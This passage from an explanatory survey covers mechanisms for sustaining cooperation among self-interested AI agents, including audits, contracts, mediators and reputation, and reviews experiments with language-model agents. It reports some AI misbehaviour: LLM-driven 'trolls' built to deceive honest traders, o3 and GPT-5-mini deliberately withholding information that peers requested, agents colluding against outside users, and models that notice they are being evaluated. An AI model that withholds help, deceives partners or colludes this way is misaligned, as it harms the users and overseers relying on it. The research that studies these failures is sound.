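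Cooperation then depends on making newcomers "pay dues". Veterans defect against newcomers part of the time while the newcomers cooperate, so a veteran with a clean record would lose by starting over. If full cooperation is worth 1 and universal defection 0, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), ignoring mistakes. If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), the dues remove about 5% of the possible gain. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, bear most of this loss.

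An entry fee has the same effect as dues without wasting anything, because someone receives the money. But one fee rarely suits everyone. The registry needs a fee of 118.5, and an agent that expected to publish for only six or seven rounds would earn less than that and stay away. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar problem when some participants are richer than others, because a fee high enough to restrain the rich keeps out the poor.

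They prefer names that are free but impossible to replace. An intermediary issues each participant at most one such name for a given setting. It uses a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to certify the name without learning what it is, much as signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper also signs the letter inside. Participants can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do, so in equilibrium nobody uses them. This restores nearly full cooperation without fees or dues. In the registry, the intermediary would have to make sure that no operator obtained two certificates, which is difficult if companies are cheap to create.

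### Why honest agents get punished

If the threat of exclusion deters every agent from skipping checks, any agent that fails an audit is innocent, and the other participants can work this out. But if the registry readmitted these agents because they were innocent, failing an audit would carry no penalty and agents would again benefit from skipping checks. At a δ of 0.9, nearly 5% of compliant agents fail an audit at some point, and this risk lowers the value of good standing from 160 to 153. Friedman and Resnick reach the same conclusion about excusing players who defect by accident, since deliberate defectors would then claim accidents too.

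Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) gives the classic model of this problem. Firms have agreed to keep output low and prices high, but each sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms keep output low as long as the price stays above a certain level. When it drops below that level, they fight a price war for several periods and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand triggers every price war, but without price wars each firm would gain by cheating.

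Punishment has to end, or errors will eventually destroy cooperation. Friedman and Resnick show this with a rule under which everyone defects forever once anyone defects. The rule sustains full cooperation, even when agents can change names for free, as long as nobody ever defects by mistake, but in a large population someone soon does.

Punishment wastes less when the evidence points to a particular party. If the registry could count infected programs but not trace them to a publisher, it would have to punish all ten agents together, as in a price war. Audits of individual packages let it punish only one. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that patient players can come close to full cooperation despite noisy evidence, if the evidence distinguishes well enough between different players' deviations. The group can then shift future payoffs from the suspect to the others instead of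 destroying them. The registry can do this by fining the suspect and sharing the fine among the other nine agents, whereas a suspension wastes whatever the suspended agent would have earned. The result requires a full-rank condition, meaning that different actions must produce linearly independent outcome patterns, so that none is a mixture of the others. Qazi considers this unrealistic for the networks he studies because no designer can list every way of cheating.

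### Who does the punishing

Someone has to find violators before anyone can exclude them. Suppose the registry has no auditor and the ten agents share the work. If each audit costs 5 and the audit rate is 0.1, each agent's share is 0.50 a round. An agent that stops auditing saves this amount, and the audit rate falls only to about 0.09, which still deters skipping at a δ of 0.9. But every agent can reason this way. If four of them stop, the rate falls to about 0.06, the δ needed to deter skipping rises to 0.92, and skipping pays again. Leaving others to punish violators is called second-order free-riding.

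Reporting a cheater can bring a risk of retaliation even when it costs no money. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market in which a cheated trader can warn everyone else. The warning helps the whole market, but only the trader who gives it risks retaliation. Friedman and Resnick report that in eBay's early years, its founder urged users to post negative feedback when it was warranted. Users were apparently reluctant because they feared getting negative feedback in return.

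Reputation systems can accidentally discourage punishment. If the record shows only that an agent refused to cooperate, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a violator looks like a violator itself. Cooperating with everyone is then safer, and violators go unpunished. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, that more detailed histories can help. If the record also shows whom the agent was dealing with and how that partner had behaved before, others can recognise a justified refusal.

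Automatic penalties mean participants don't have to do the punishing, but someone still has to pay for the audits. The registry can charge agents a compulsory fee of 0.50 a round and collect it before granting access. This is harder to evade than a duty to perform audits, which an agent could neglect.

### Contracts and mediators

Repeated dealings help only parties that expect to stay. Contracts and mediators can make cooperation profitable even in a single encounter.

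Tewolde and colleagues define a contract as a set of payments between the players that depend on what each of them does, so that whatever one receives another pays. Suppose one agent can run a check that costs it 1 and is worth 10 to another agent. Without a contract, the first agent has no reason to run the check. If the second commits to paying 5 for it, the first gains 4 and the second gains 5.

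In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1, and its partner gets 0 + 2 = 2. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. In the registry, an agent that skips a check could owe 1 to each agent that complied. A lone skipper would then pay 9, more than it gains by skipping.

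This assumes that everyone can see who skipped. If audits are as rare and unreliable as the registry's, an agent that fails one has to pay each of the nine others about 11.9, which again totals 106.7. The contract doesn't reduce the need for audits, but it does offset the losses from false alarms, because each compliant agent pays out 0.53 a round by mistake and on average receives the same amount from the mistakes of others. But every agent now profits when another fails an audit, so none of them should do the auditing.

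Whether commitments produce cooperation depends on how they are made. As Tewolde and colleagues recount, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that side payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each player commits to them on its own. Later designs therefore require the players to accept a contract before it takes effect. Letting one player commit publicly to its move doesn't solve the dilemma either, because the other still does better by defecting.

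A mediator is a third party that agents may choose to let move for them, following a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player, so the other gets at most 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better.

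In the registry example, a publishing service could run the security check on everyone's packages if all ten agents join, and on nobody's otherwise. If the other nine join, an agent gets 16 by joining and 6 by staying out. The service runs the checks itself, so no audits are needed, but a single refusal, even an accidental one, ends the checks for everybody.

Agents have more reason to refuse under a more tolerant plan. If the service ran the checks whenever at least six agents joined, six could join and earn 8 each while the other four stayed out, skipped their checks and earned 18 each. No agent that had joined would leave, because all checks would then stop and its payoff would fall to 6. No agent that had stayed out would join, because its payoff would fall from 18 to 10.

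### What the CoopEval theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in *CoopEval* covers contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation. It applies to any game in which finitely many players choose at the same time among finitely many actions. Let s* be an equilibrium of the game, and let a be a combination of actions that every player prefers to s*, so that uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for each player i. With a mediator or a contract, the game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players obtain the payoffs of a. The same holds for repetition and reputation with full histories if δ is high enough. The strategies in a subgame perfect equilibrium remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

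Each proof uses a form of grim trigger, in which the players follow a until someone deviates and then switch to s*. Under repetition, a player gains at most a fixed amount M by deviating, and in later rounds loses the sum of δ^l × (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(s*)) over l = 1, 2, 3, …. This sum exceeds M once δ is close enough to 1. Under reputation, an agent loses its good standing only by failing to cooperate with partners who are all in good standing, and agents play s* whenever they meet someone who has lost it.

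The mediator in the proof plays the action profile a if everyone delegates. If someone doesn't, it plays s* for those who do. Under the contract, each player that does its part of the profile receives a payment from every other player, and the payments are large enough to make doing so its best choice whatever the others do. Players must first agree on a mediator or contract, so the strategies also cover that stage. Everyone proposes the one from the proof, votes only for it, and plays s* if another wins.

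A weaker version holds when agents see only the last k rounds. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if k and δ are large enough, but the threats that support it may no longer be credible. In the prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 0.8, two rounds are enough, because the discounted loss from two rounds of punishment (0.8 + 0.64) exceeds the gain of 1 from defecting.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that agents will reach it. Tewolde and colleagues stress that universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study, under any of these arrangements. If everyone else defects and rejects every contract, a single agent gains nothing by behaving differently.

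The registry's exclusion rule has this weakness too. Access is worth 153 only while the others comply. If two of the other nine always skip, and newcomers who also skip replace them whenever the registry excludes them, a compliant agent earns 12 a round instead of 16. The expected loss from skipping then falls from 10.3 to 7.75, just below the gain of 8, so a third agent has reason to skip, and then so do the rest. A sufficiently high fine still deters skipping when others skip, because the gain from skipping is 8 however many of them do.

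A registry can remove the bad equilibrium by making the contract a condition of access. Once everyone has signed, complying is the best choice whatever the others do. Requiring agents to sign goes beyond the arrangements in the theorem, which leave every player free to act as it would have without them. It also requires a registry owner who can turn agents away. The theorem assumes that players observe each other's past actions exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to a registry with imperfect audits.

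### Collusion against outsiders

The firms in Green and Porter's model are a cartel that cooperates at its customers' expense. The same mathematics applies equally to agents that cooperate to keep a registry safe. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* lists conditions that make collusion stable: a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly, members who can observe each other, high barriers to entry, and credible punishment for those who break ranks. Persistent identities, shared logs and exclusion create most of these conditions.

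Suppose some kind of flaw harms only users outside the registry. The ten agents could agree to let each other's unchecked packages through, which would save each agent 10 per round, and to exclude anyone who objected.

One way to break up collusion is to reward members for reporting it. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* proposes the same for AI agents, with immunity for the first to hand over its logs and less leniency for those that follow. At a δ of 0.9, the pact in the registry is worth 90 in future savings to each member, so a reward above 90 would make reporting profitable. A smaller reward might be enough if members feared that someone else would report first.

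The registry's operators can also choose what to make visible. The European Commission required container shipping companies to stop announcing non-binding price increases, because the announcements allowed them to signal their plans to one another. A shared system could likewise publish receipts for safety checks while keeping bids and prices confidential.

A high price for new identities makes exclusion effective, but this barrier to entry also protects colluding groups from newcomers, who can break them up. For example, when a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the three incumbents stopped coordinating to keep low-cost offers off the market. Friedman and Resnick's free but irreplaceable names avoid this trade-off because honest newcomers pay nothing for them.

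These measures make collusion harder but not impossible. They also depend on someone outside the group to decide which agreements are harmful, since members have no reason to report a pact that benefits them all.

### Contracts that can't cover every case

The contracts discussed so far specify in advance exactly what each agent must do, which isn't always possible. Drawing on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that if contracts can't distinguish all relevant future circumstances, some welfare loss remains that no common mechanism can eliminate. Ng and Shen describe this loss as a "cooperation gap" between what self-interested agents do in equilibrium and what would be best for the group.

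A variation on the registry shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a check costs 10 per package, and skipping it does 40 of damage to others for half the packages and none for the rest. The agent can tell which is which, but nobody could describe the difference in a contract. The agent gains 10 by skipping either kind, so a single penalty for skipping deters both or neither. If it deters both, half the checks are wasted, at an average cost of 5 per package. If it deters neither, the group loses a net 30 on half the packages, or 15 on average. The best available penalty therefore leaves the group 5 per package worse off than if the agent checked only the packages where skipping does damage.

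An agent that gave other participants' losses more than a quarter of the weight of its own would check exactly the packages that need it, even without a penalty. Huang and colleagues also use prosocial agents, which consider others' welfare as well as their own. According to Ng and Shen, Huang and colleagues show that such agents can close the gap, and create them by adding a system prompt that tells each agent to maximise the group's welfare.

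However, operators can delete that instruction, so the gap doesn't justify giving up penalties, though it is a reason to welcome prosocial agents. In the example, enforcing every check reduces the loss from 15 to 5 even if no agent cares about the others. More detailed receipts could reduce the loss further if they recorded something that distinguishes the two kinds of package, such as how many other programs depend on each one.

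## Experiments on contracts, mediators and reputation among language-model agents

Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation can each make cooperation an equilibrium, but universal defection usually remains one too, so theory is not enough to predict which equilibrium language models will choose. In the broadest test so far, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four social dilemmas with and without these arrangements and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

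### Four games and six models

One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps one unit or contributes it, and each contributed unit gives every player half a unit. Each player gets 1.5 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, but a player that keeps its unit while the other two contribute gets 2.

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the player that named the lower price receives that price plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Two players that name 5 get 5 each, but a player that undercuts to 4 gets 6. Players also gain by undercutting 4 with 3 and 3 with 2, so rational players end up with 2 each. In the trust game, the first player can invest and the second can share the returns. Both get 10 if the second player shares, but a second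 player that keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing. A first player that expects this doesn't invest, and both get 4.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. Under repetition and reputation, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, and the models saw the last three rounds. In theory, that probability is well above the level needed to sustain cooperation in all four games.

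With repetition, a model played with the same partners every round. With reputation, it met new partners every round and saw their records, which in one version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, the models had to write the rules themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or a contract, they all voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game.

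The results are on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not computed |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | not computed |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
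| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and scored −0.13, worse than if every model had defected, because the others exploited it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the one-round prisoner's dilemma with nine models, most of them newer.

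Contracts did well partly because one good drafter was often enough. In most games, at least one proposal won approval from every participant 70% to 90% of the time, and models accepted the winning contract even more often. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. In the trust game, most models' proposals succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time.

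Mediation fell short of contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A publishing service that needs all ten agents to join couldn't rely on a model that does this.

Payoffs can be unequal even when the average across agents is high. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. This is possible because players can pay each other, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous.

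### Why selection raised cooperation

The last column of the table shows what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a calculation in which a model's share grows when the model earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The calculation needs a payoff for every match-up of models, which reputation doesn't provide because partners change every round.

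Without an arrangement, selection removed the models that still cooperated. GPT-4o lost points to the others, its share shrank, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With a mediator, selection favored models that delegated. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 because it often declined to delegate and missed the gains, while both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85. As GPT-4o's share fell, the remaining models met fewer partners that refused to delegate, until nearly all of them received the full cooperative payoff.

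Selfishness did not prevent this. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to maximise their own points and rarely cited everyone's welfare. Operators that choose agents only by their earnings could therefore push a shared system towards cooperation, provided that the arrangement is already in place.

However, selection could only change the shares of six existing models. It could not produce an agent designed to exploit the arrangement, and a dishonest operator has a strong incentive to build one. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

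### Eighteen traders and a growing number of saboteurs

Ng and Shen tested agents built to do damage. In their simulated market, 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 traded for 200 rounds. Each could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two. Each agent could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. A fifth of all stocks spoiled each round, which discouraged hoarding. The prompt told each agent that it had no loyalty to others and should maximise its own utility.

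From round 51, Ng and Shen added "trolls", simple programs that always defected. There were 4 at first, 8 from round 101 and 16 from round 151, when they made up nearly half the market. In the baseline, agents could only send messages. Seven other runs each added a mechanism:

- **Mediation:** a neutral program carried out any trade that both parties delegated to it.
- **Network rewiring:** agents saw public reputation scores and could cut links to bad partners and ask for new ones.
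- **Governance:** an automatic regulator warned, fined and suspended agents.
- **Contracts:** two agents could sign a contract with a penalty of 6 for breach.
- **Global reputation:** agents saw reputation scores but could not change their neighbours.
- **Complaints:** agents could pay a fee to have an adjudicator examine a defector.
- **Costly sanctions:** agents could spend their own utility to punish others.

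The table gives the average utility that honest agents accumulated.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 51–100, 4 trolls | Rounds 101–150, 8 trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
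| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

The market worked fairly well with messages alone. Its agents dealt with the same neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered how each had behaved, so this baseline resembles *CoopEval*'s repeated games more than its single-round games, where defection was universal. The other conditions therefore show what a mechanism adds to repeated dealings.

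Mediation added 29%. Delegating to the mediator cost nothing, and when both parties did so, neither could defect. Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Ng and Shen report no defections in the remaining trades, and suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating there too.

Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but fell below the baseline here. One difference is that traders here had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each deal, which took more effort than the single vote in *CoopEval* on a contract for the whole game. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 in the baseline and 8,330 under mediation.

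The number of trades explains only part of the result. Agents in the baseline traded more than agents under mediation but earned less, and contracts cut trades by 78% but utility by only about 7%. Trades under contract were probably larger, which may also explain why agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. A fixed penalty of 6 deters small breaches better than large ones. An agent that keeps three units it promised to deliver and swaps them elsewhere for goods worth 9 is better off even after the penalty.

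Each condition ran only once, so the order of neighbouring rows could change in a second run. The gap between mediation and the baseline is larger than the gaps between neighbouring rows and appears in all four periods.

Next, Ng and Shen replaced the simple trolls with trolls driven by DeepSeek-V3 and revised the trolls' instructions six times to find the most damaging attack on mediation. With the first version, honest agents earned 14.0% more than they had with simple trolls, an increase Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading the new trolls brought in. The next four versions reduced honest agents' utility by 2.4% to 6.7%.

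The sixth reduced it by 13.3%, to 1,350. These trolls cited real trades from the public ledger and added claims about motive that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They sent 1,099 such messages and 766 tempting offers meant to waste the honest agents' goods and attention. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

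Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken" because honest agents still gained in every round, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. They didn't test the baseline or any other mechanism against the same attack, and the 14.0% rise shows how much results can vary between versions that ran only once. The trolls also attacked only the traders. The simulation carried out the mediated trades, so no troll could bribe, deceive or overload the mediator.

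### When reputation helps

Reputation performed poorly in both experiments, but Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, found that it prevented cooperation from collapsing. In their system, RepuNet, each agent writes a short assessment of its partner after every encounter, with a score from −1 to 1. Agents also assess themselves and pass on gossip when an encounter leaves them particularly satisfied or dissatisfied. They then decide whether to keep the partner or cut the link.

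Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three scenarios: the prisoner's dilemma, an investment game, and one in which agents volunteer for a shared resource. Cooperation broke down in all three without RepuNet, but with it, cooperative agents formed lasting clusters and shut out those that exploited others. According to Ng and Shen, RepuNet raised the cooperation rate from 0.19 to 0.85.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that agents in RepuNet can choose their partners. An agent with a bad record loses partners, who give up little by dropping it. *CoopEval* assigned partners at random every round, and agents could not refuse them. They could respond to a bad record only by defecting, which could damage their own records.

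The marketplace results fit this explanation. Publishing scores alone gave 1,105, while scores combined with the freedom to change neighbours gave 1,352. The scores were also a weak signal because they started at a perfect 1.0 and moved only a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. A newly arrived troll still had 0.53 after six defections in a row. In their analysis of easily replaced names, Friedman and Resnick recommend making newcomers earn trust instead. But global reputation did worse than the baseline even before the first troll arrived, so generous scores can't be the whole explanation.

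Removing any single component of RepuNet lowered cooperation, so partner choice isn't the only part that matters. Its agents may also have behaved better because the system repeatedly made them reflect on their own reputation. *CoopEval*'s players, by contrast, received only records of past moves and had to interpret them on their own.

The models used reputation badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. An agent has no reason to build a good record if others don't treat it better for having one. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the models' reasoning, and reciprocity never appeared. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most models other than Gemini also defected in at least half of first rounds, so many records were bad from the start.

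In *CoopEval*, models cooperated less when they saw detailed histories (0.23 compared with 0.32), although the paper's theorem relies on such histories. In a further test in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation was also lower when histories were longer and another round was more likely, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long records poorly. If so, a registry should give agents a short assessment of each participant instead of a full log.

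Newer models differ in how much reputation affects them. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed three models in a simulation where each instance earns credits to pay for its own computing. Each model repeatedly chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another instance. When told that future partners would see their choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, because it already valued most partners' credits as much as its own, which left little room for reputation to make it more cooperative.

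The same experiment suggests that the instruction to maximise points contributed to *CoopEval*'s very low baseline. Perrault and Wilder normally told models that there was no correct answer. When they instead said that the interaction was an evaluation that would be run many times and scored by the model's average credits, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 cooperated much less. The instruction to maximise points is still the more realistic test for self-interested operators.

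### Whose reputation is it?

In these experiments, nobody could restart an agent under a new name to erase its record. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need. A reputation is useful to others only if the agent will keep behaving as it did when it earned that reputation, and it deters misconduct only if the party responsible bears the later loss. Neither is certain when an operator can copy an agent, change its instructions or replace the model behind it.

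Perrault and Wilder offered GPT-5.6 Sol a choice that would shut down its own instance but give another instance 10,000 extra credits. The model usually accepted when they called the other instance its "continuation" and almost never when they called it a "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both said that the other instance had a copy of the model's entire context. A model's sense of identity may therefore be only loosely fixed, and whether a penalty on an agent's future self deters the agent may depend on how someone describes the relationship between them.

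Attaching the record to the operator, which stays the same when the model changes, answers much of Hu and colleagues' objection, though the record may still be a poor predictor of a new model's behavior. Operators can also try to start over under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that can take the assets entrusted to it and then build a new identity. According to the paper, exclusion, legal liability and costly re-entry can make identities last even when nobody knows exactly who is behind them.

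*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined public registries on three blockchains that follow ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents and collecting feedback on them. It found that most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and that manipulation of reputations through multiple false identities was widespread on all three blockchains. It recommends accepting feedback only from verifiable interactions and making ratings more expensive to influence as the stakes rise. Agents in the RepuNet simulation could trust gossip far more than users of these registries can, because no one in the simulation was creating false identities to spread it.

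### Points, printed rules and perfect enforcement

The experiments with contracts and mediators leave out most of what makes enforcement difficult. In *CoopEval*, the software had access to every player's move and applied every payment correctly. Under the prisoner's dilemma contract described above, a lone defector gains 1 but has to pay its partner 2, so it loses by defecting. If the payment depended on the registry's audits, which raise the chance of a penalty by only 7.5 percentage points, defecting would increase the expected payment by 0.15, far less than the gain of 1. Deterring defection would then require a payment of 13.3, more than four times the highest payoff in the game, and players would have to be able to pay it.

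Mediation avoids this difficulty, but only for checks that the mediator can run itself.

The models also received the rules and payoffs in the prompt, in a standard format. Operators in a real registry may not know the audit rate, and their agents may have to find the relevant rule in a long manual. The high acceptance of contracts in *CoopEval* therefore shows that models can recognise a good bargain when the prompt states the terms, but not whether they would find or understand the same terms in ordinary work.

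Finally, the agents played for points. Perrault and Wilder observe that models can't receive money and might not want it, so researchers rely on the models' willingness to treat imaginary rewards as real. Some models remark on the artificial setting. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of the sampled responses before the experimenters mentioned one, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Perrault and Wilder regard such rates as a minimum, because models often fail to mention an evaluation even when told about it. None of the experiments included an operator that could lose real income and respond by rewriting its agent's instructions.

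### The same rules with a different model

Making honesty the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will be honest. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This auction is strategy-proof, meaning that bidding one's true valuation is the best choice whatever the others bid, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does.

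Agents running Llama 4 Scout won all 30 of their auctions with a bid of exactly 90, their true valuation. Agents running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, with winning bids ranging from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest valuation won all 60 auctions, so looking only at who won would not reveal this difference.

These errors were harmless because the next-highest valuation was 65. A bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90 to a rival bidding 80, and a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss of 5 against a rival bidding 95. The experiment covered only two small models from one developer, so it shows that the guarantee can fail but not how often.

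Kundu and colleagues found larger differences between models when they told each agent how similar its partner's decisions were to its own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice may prefer to cooperate, since both would then do so. Six of nine models always defected in the prisoner's dilemma at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.

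Similarity signals ranked among the three most effective arrangements overall. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were only random noise, so a dishonest operator might get agents to cooperate by inventing a score. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, and most shared systems have more than two.

An operator can replace its agent's model without telling anyone. A registry that has tested its rules with one model would have to test them again with the next. It would also have to check what the agents do, as well as whether the overall outcome looks good.

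### Withholding help that costs nothing

The theory of enforcement assumes that agents defect because they gain from it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that gain and still found poor cooperation. In their experiment, ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Over 20 rounds, agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

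A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, any remaining shortfall had to come mainly from agents that didn't send what others asked for. When software answered all the requests, the shortfall had to come from agents that failed to ask or to submit.

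| Model | Tasks completed in ordinary runs | With automatic requests | With automatic answers | Requests answered in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |

The first three columns of figures are percentages of the simple program's total. The last column can exceed 100% because it counts information that agents sent without a request.

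The results clearly suggest that o3 and GPT-5-mini withheld information. Both did almost everything right when software answered requests for them, but left many requests unanswered when it didn't. Yadav and colleagues also found explicit decisions not to share in the models' private reasoning. The results for o3-mini are less clear. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, and its performance collapsed only when software began sending requests for every missing piece. It may have struggled with the volume, so automating the requests probably didn't isolate the cause under study.

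The eight models tested, mostly from 2025, are too few to establish how cooperation depends on capability. The remedies are more informative. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task. A small bonus for each truthful answer greatly increased sharing by models that had withheld information.

A registry could run into the same problem if it set its fine at exactly 106.7. An agent would then do equally well by skipping the check or running it, so it might still skip. The fine, or a reward for passing an audit, has to make running the check clearly more profitable.

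## Experiments on peer punishment and reporting

In the experiments on contracts and mediators, software applied every penalty. In many shared systems, participants have to punish or report rule-breakers themselves. Self-interested agents are expected to leave this to others, which is called second-order free-riding. People often punish anyway, so their behavior is a useful benchmark for language models.

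### What people do

In the standard experiment, four people play a public goods game for ten rounds. Each gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group gains 0.6. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less and less.

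In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce someone's earnings. In a common version, each token spent removes three from the target. A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, and the other three can cancel that gain by spending four between them. A purely selfish player would not spend any in the last round, when no future contributions are at stake.

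Many people spend tokens to punish others, and contributions recover. In the human data that Teo (2026) uses in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, players contributed an average of 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

People also come to prefer groups that can punish. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Players who had first avoided the group with sanctions increasingly joined it, and by the final rounds 92.9% of players were in it. Free-riding there had almost disappeared.

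Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that players in some societies also punished those who contributed a lot. One explanation is that free-riders were taking revenge for having been punished. Whatever the motive, punishing high contributors weakens the incentive to contribute.

### Models that join the punishing group but seldom punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, repeated Gürerk's experiment with language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave the recipient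 one token or took three away. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend.

An agent earned 52 a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. With all seven in one group, an agent that kept its 20 tokens gained 15.4. The other six could make this unprofitable by spending just one token each on punishment, which would remove 18. The prompts explained these rules but suggested no goal. Agents couldn't talk to each other, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't recognise an earlier free-rider.

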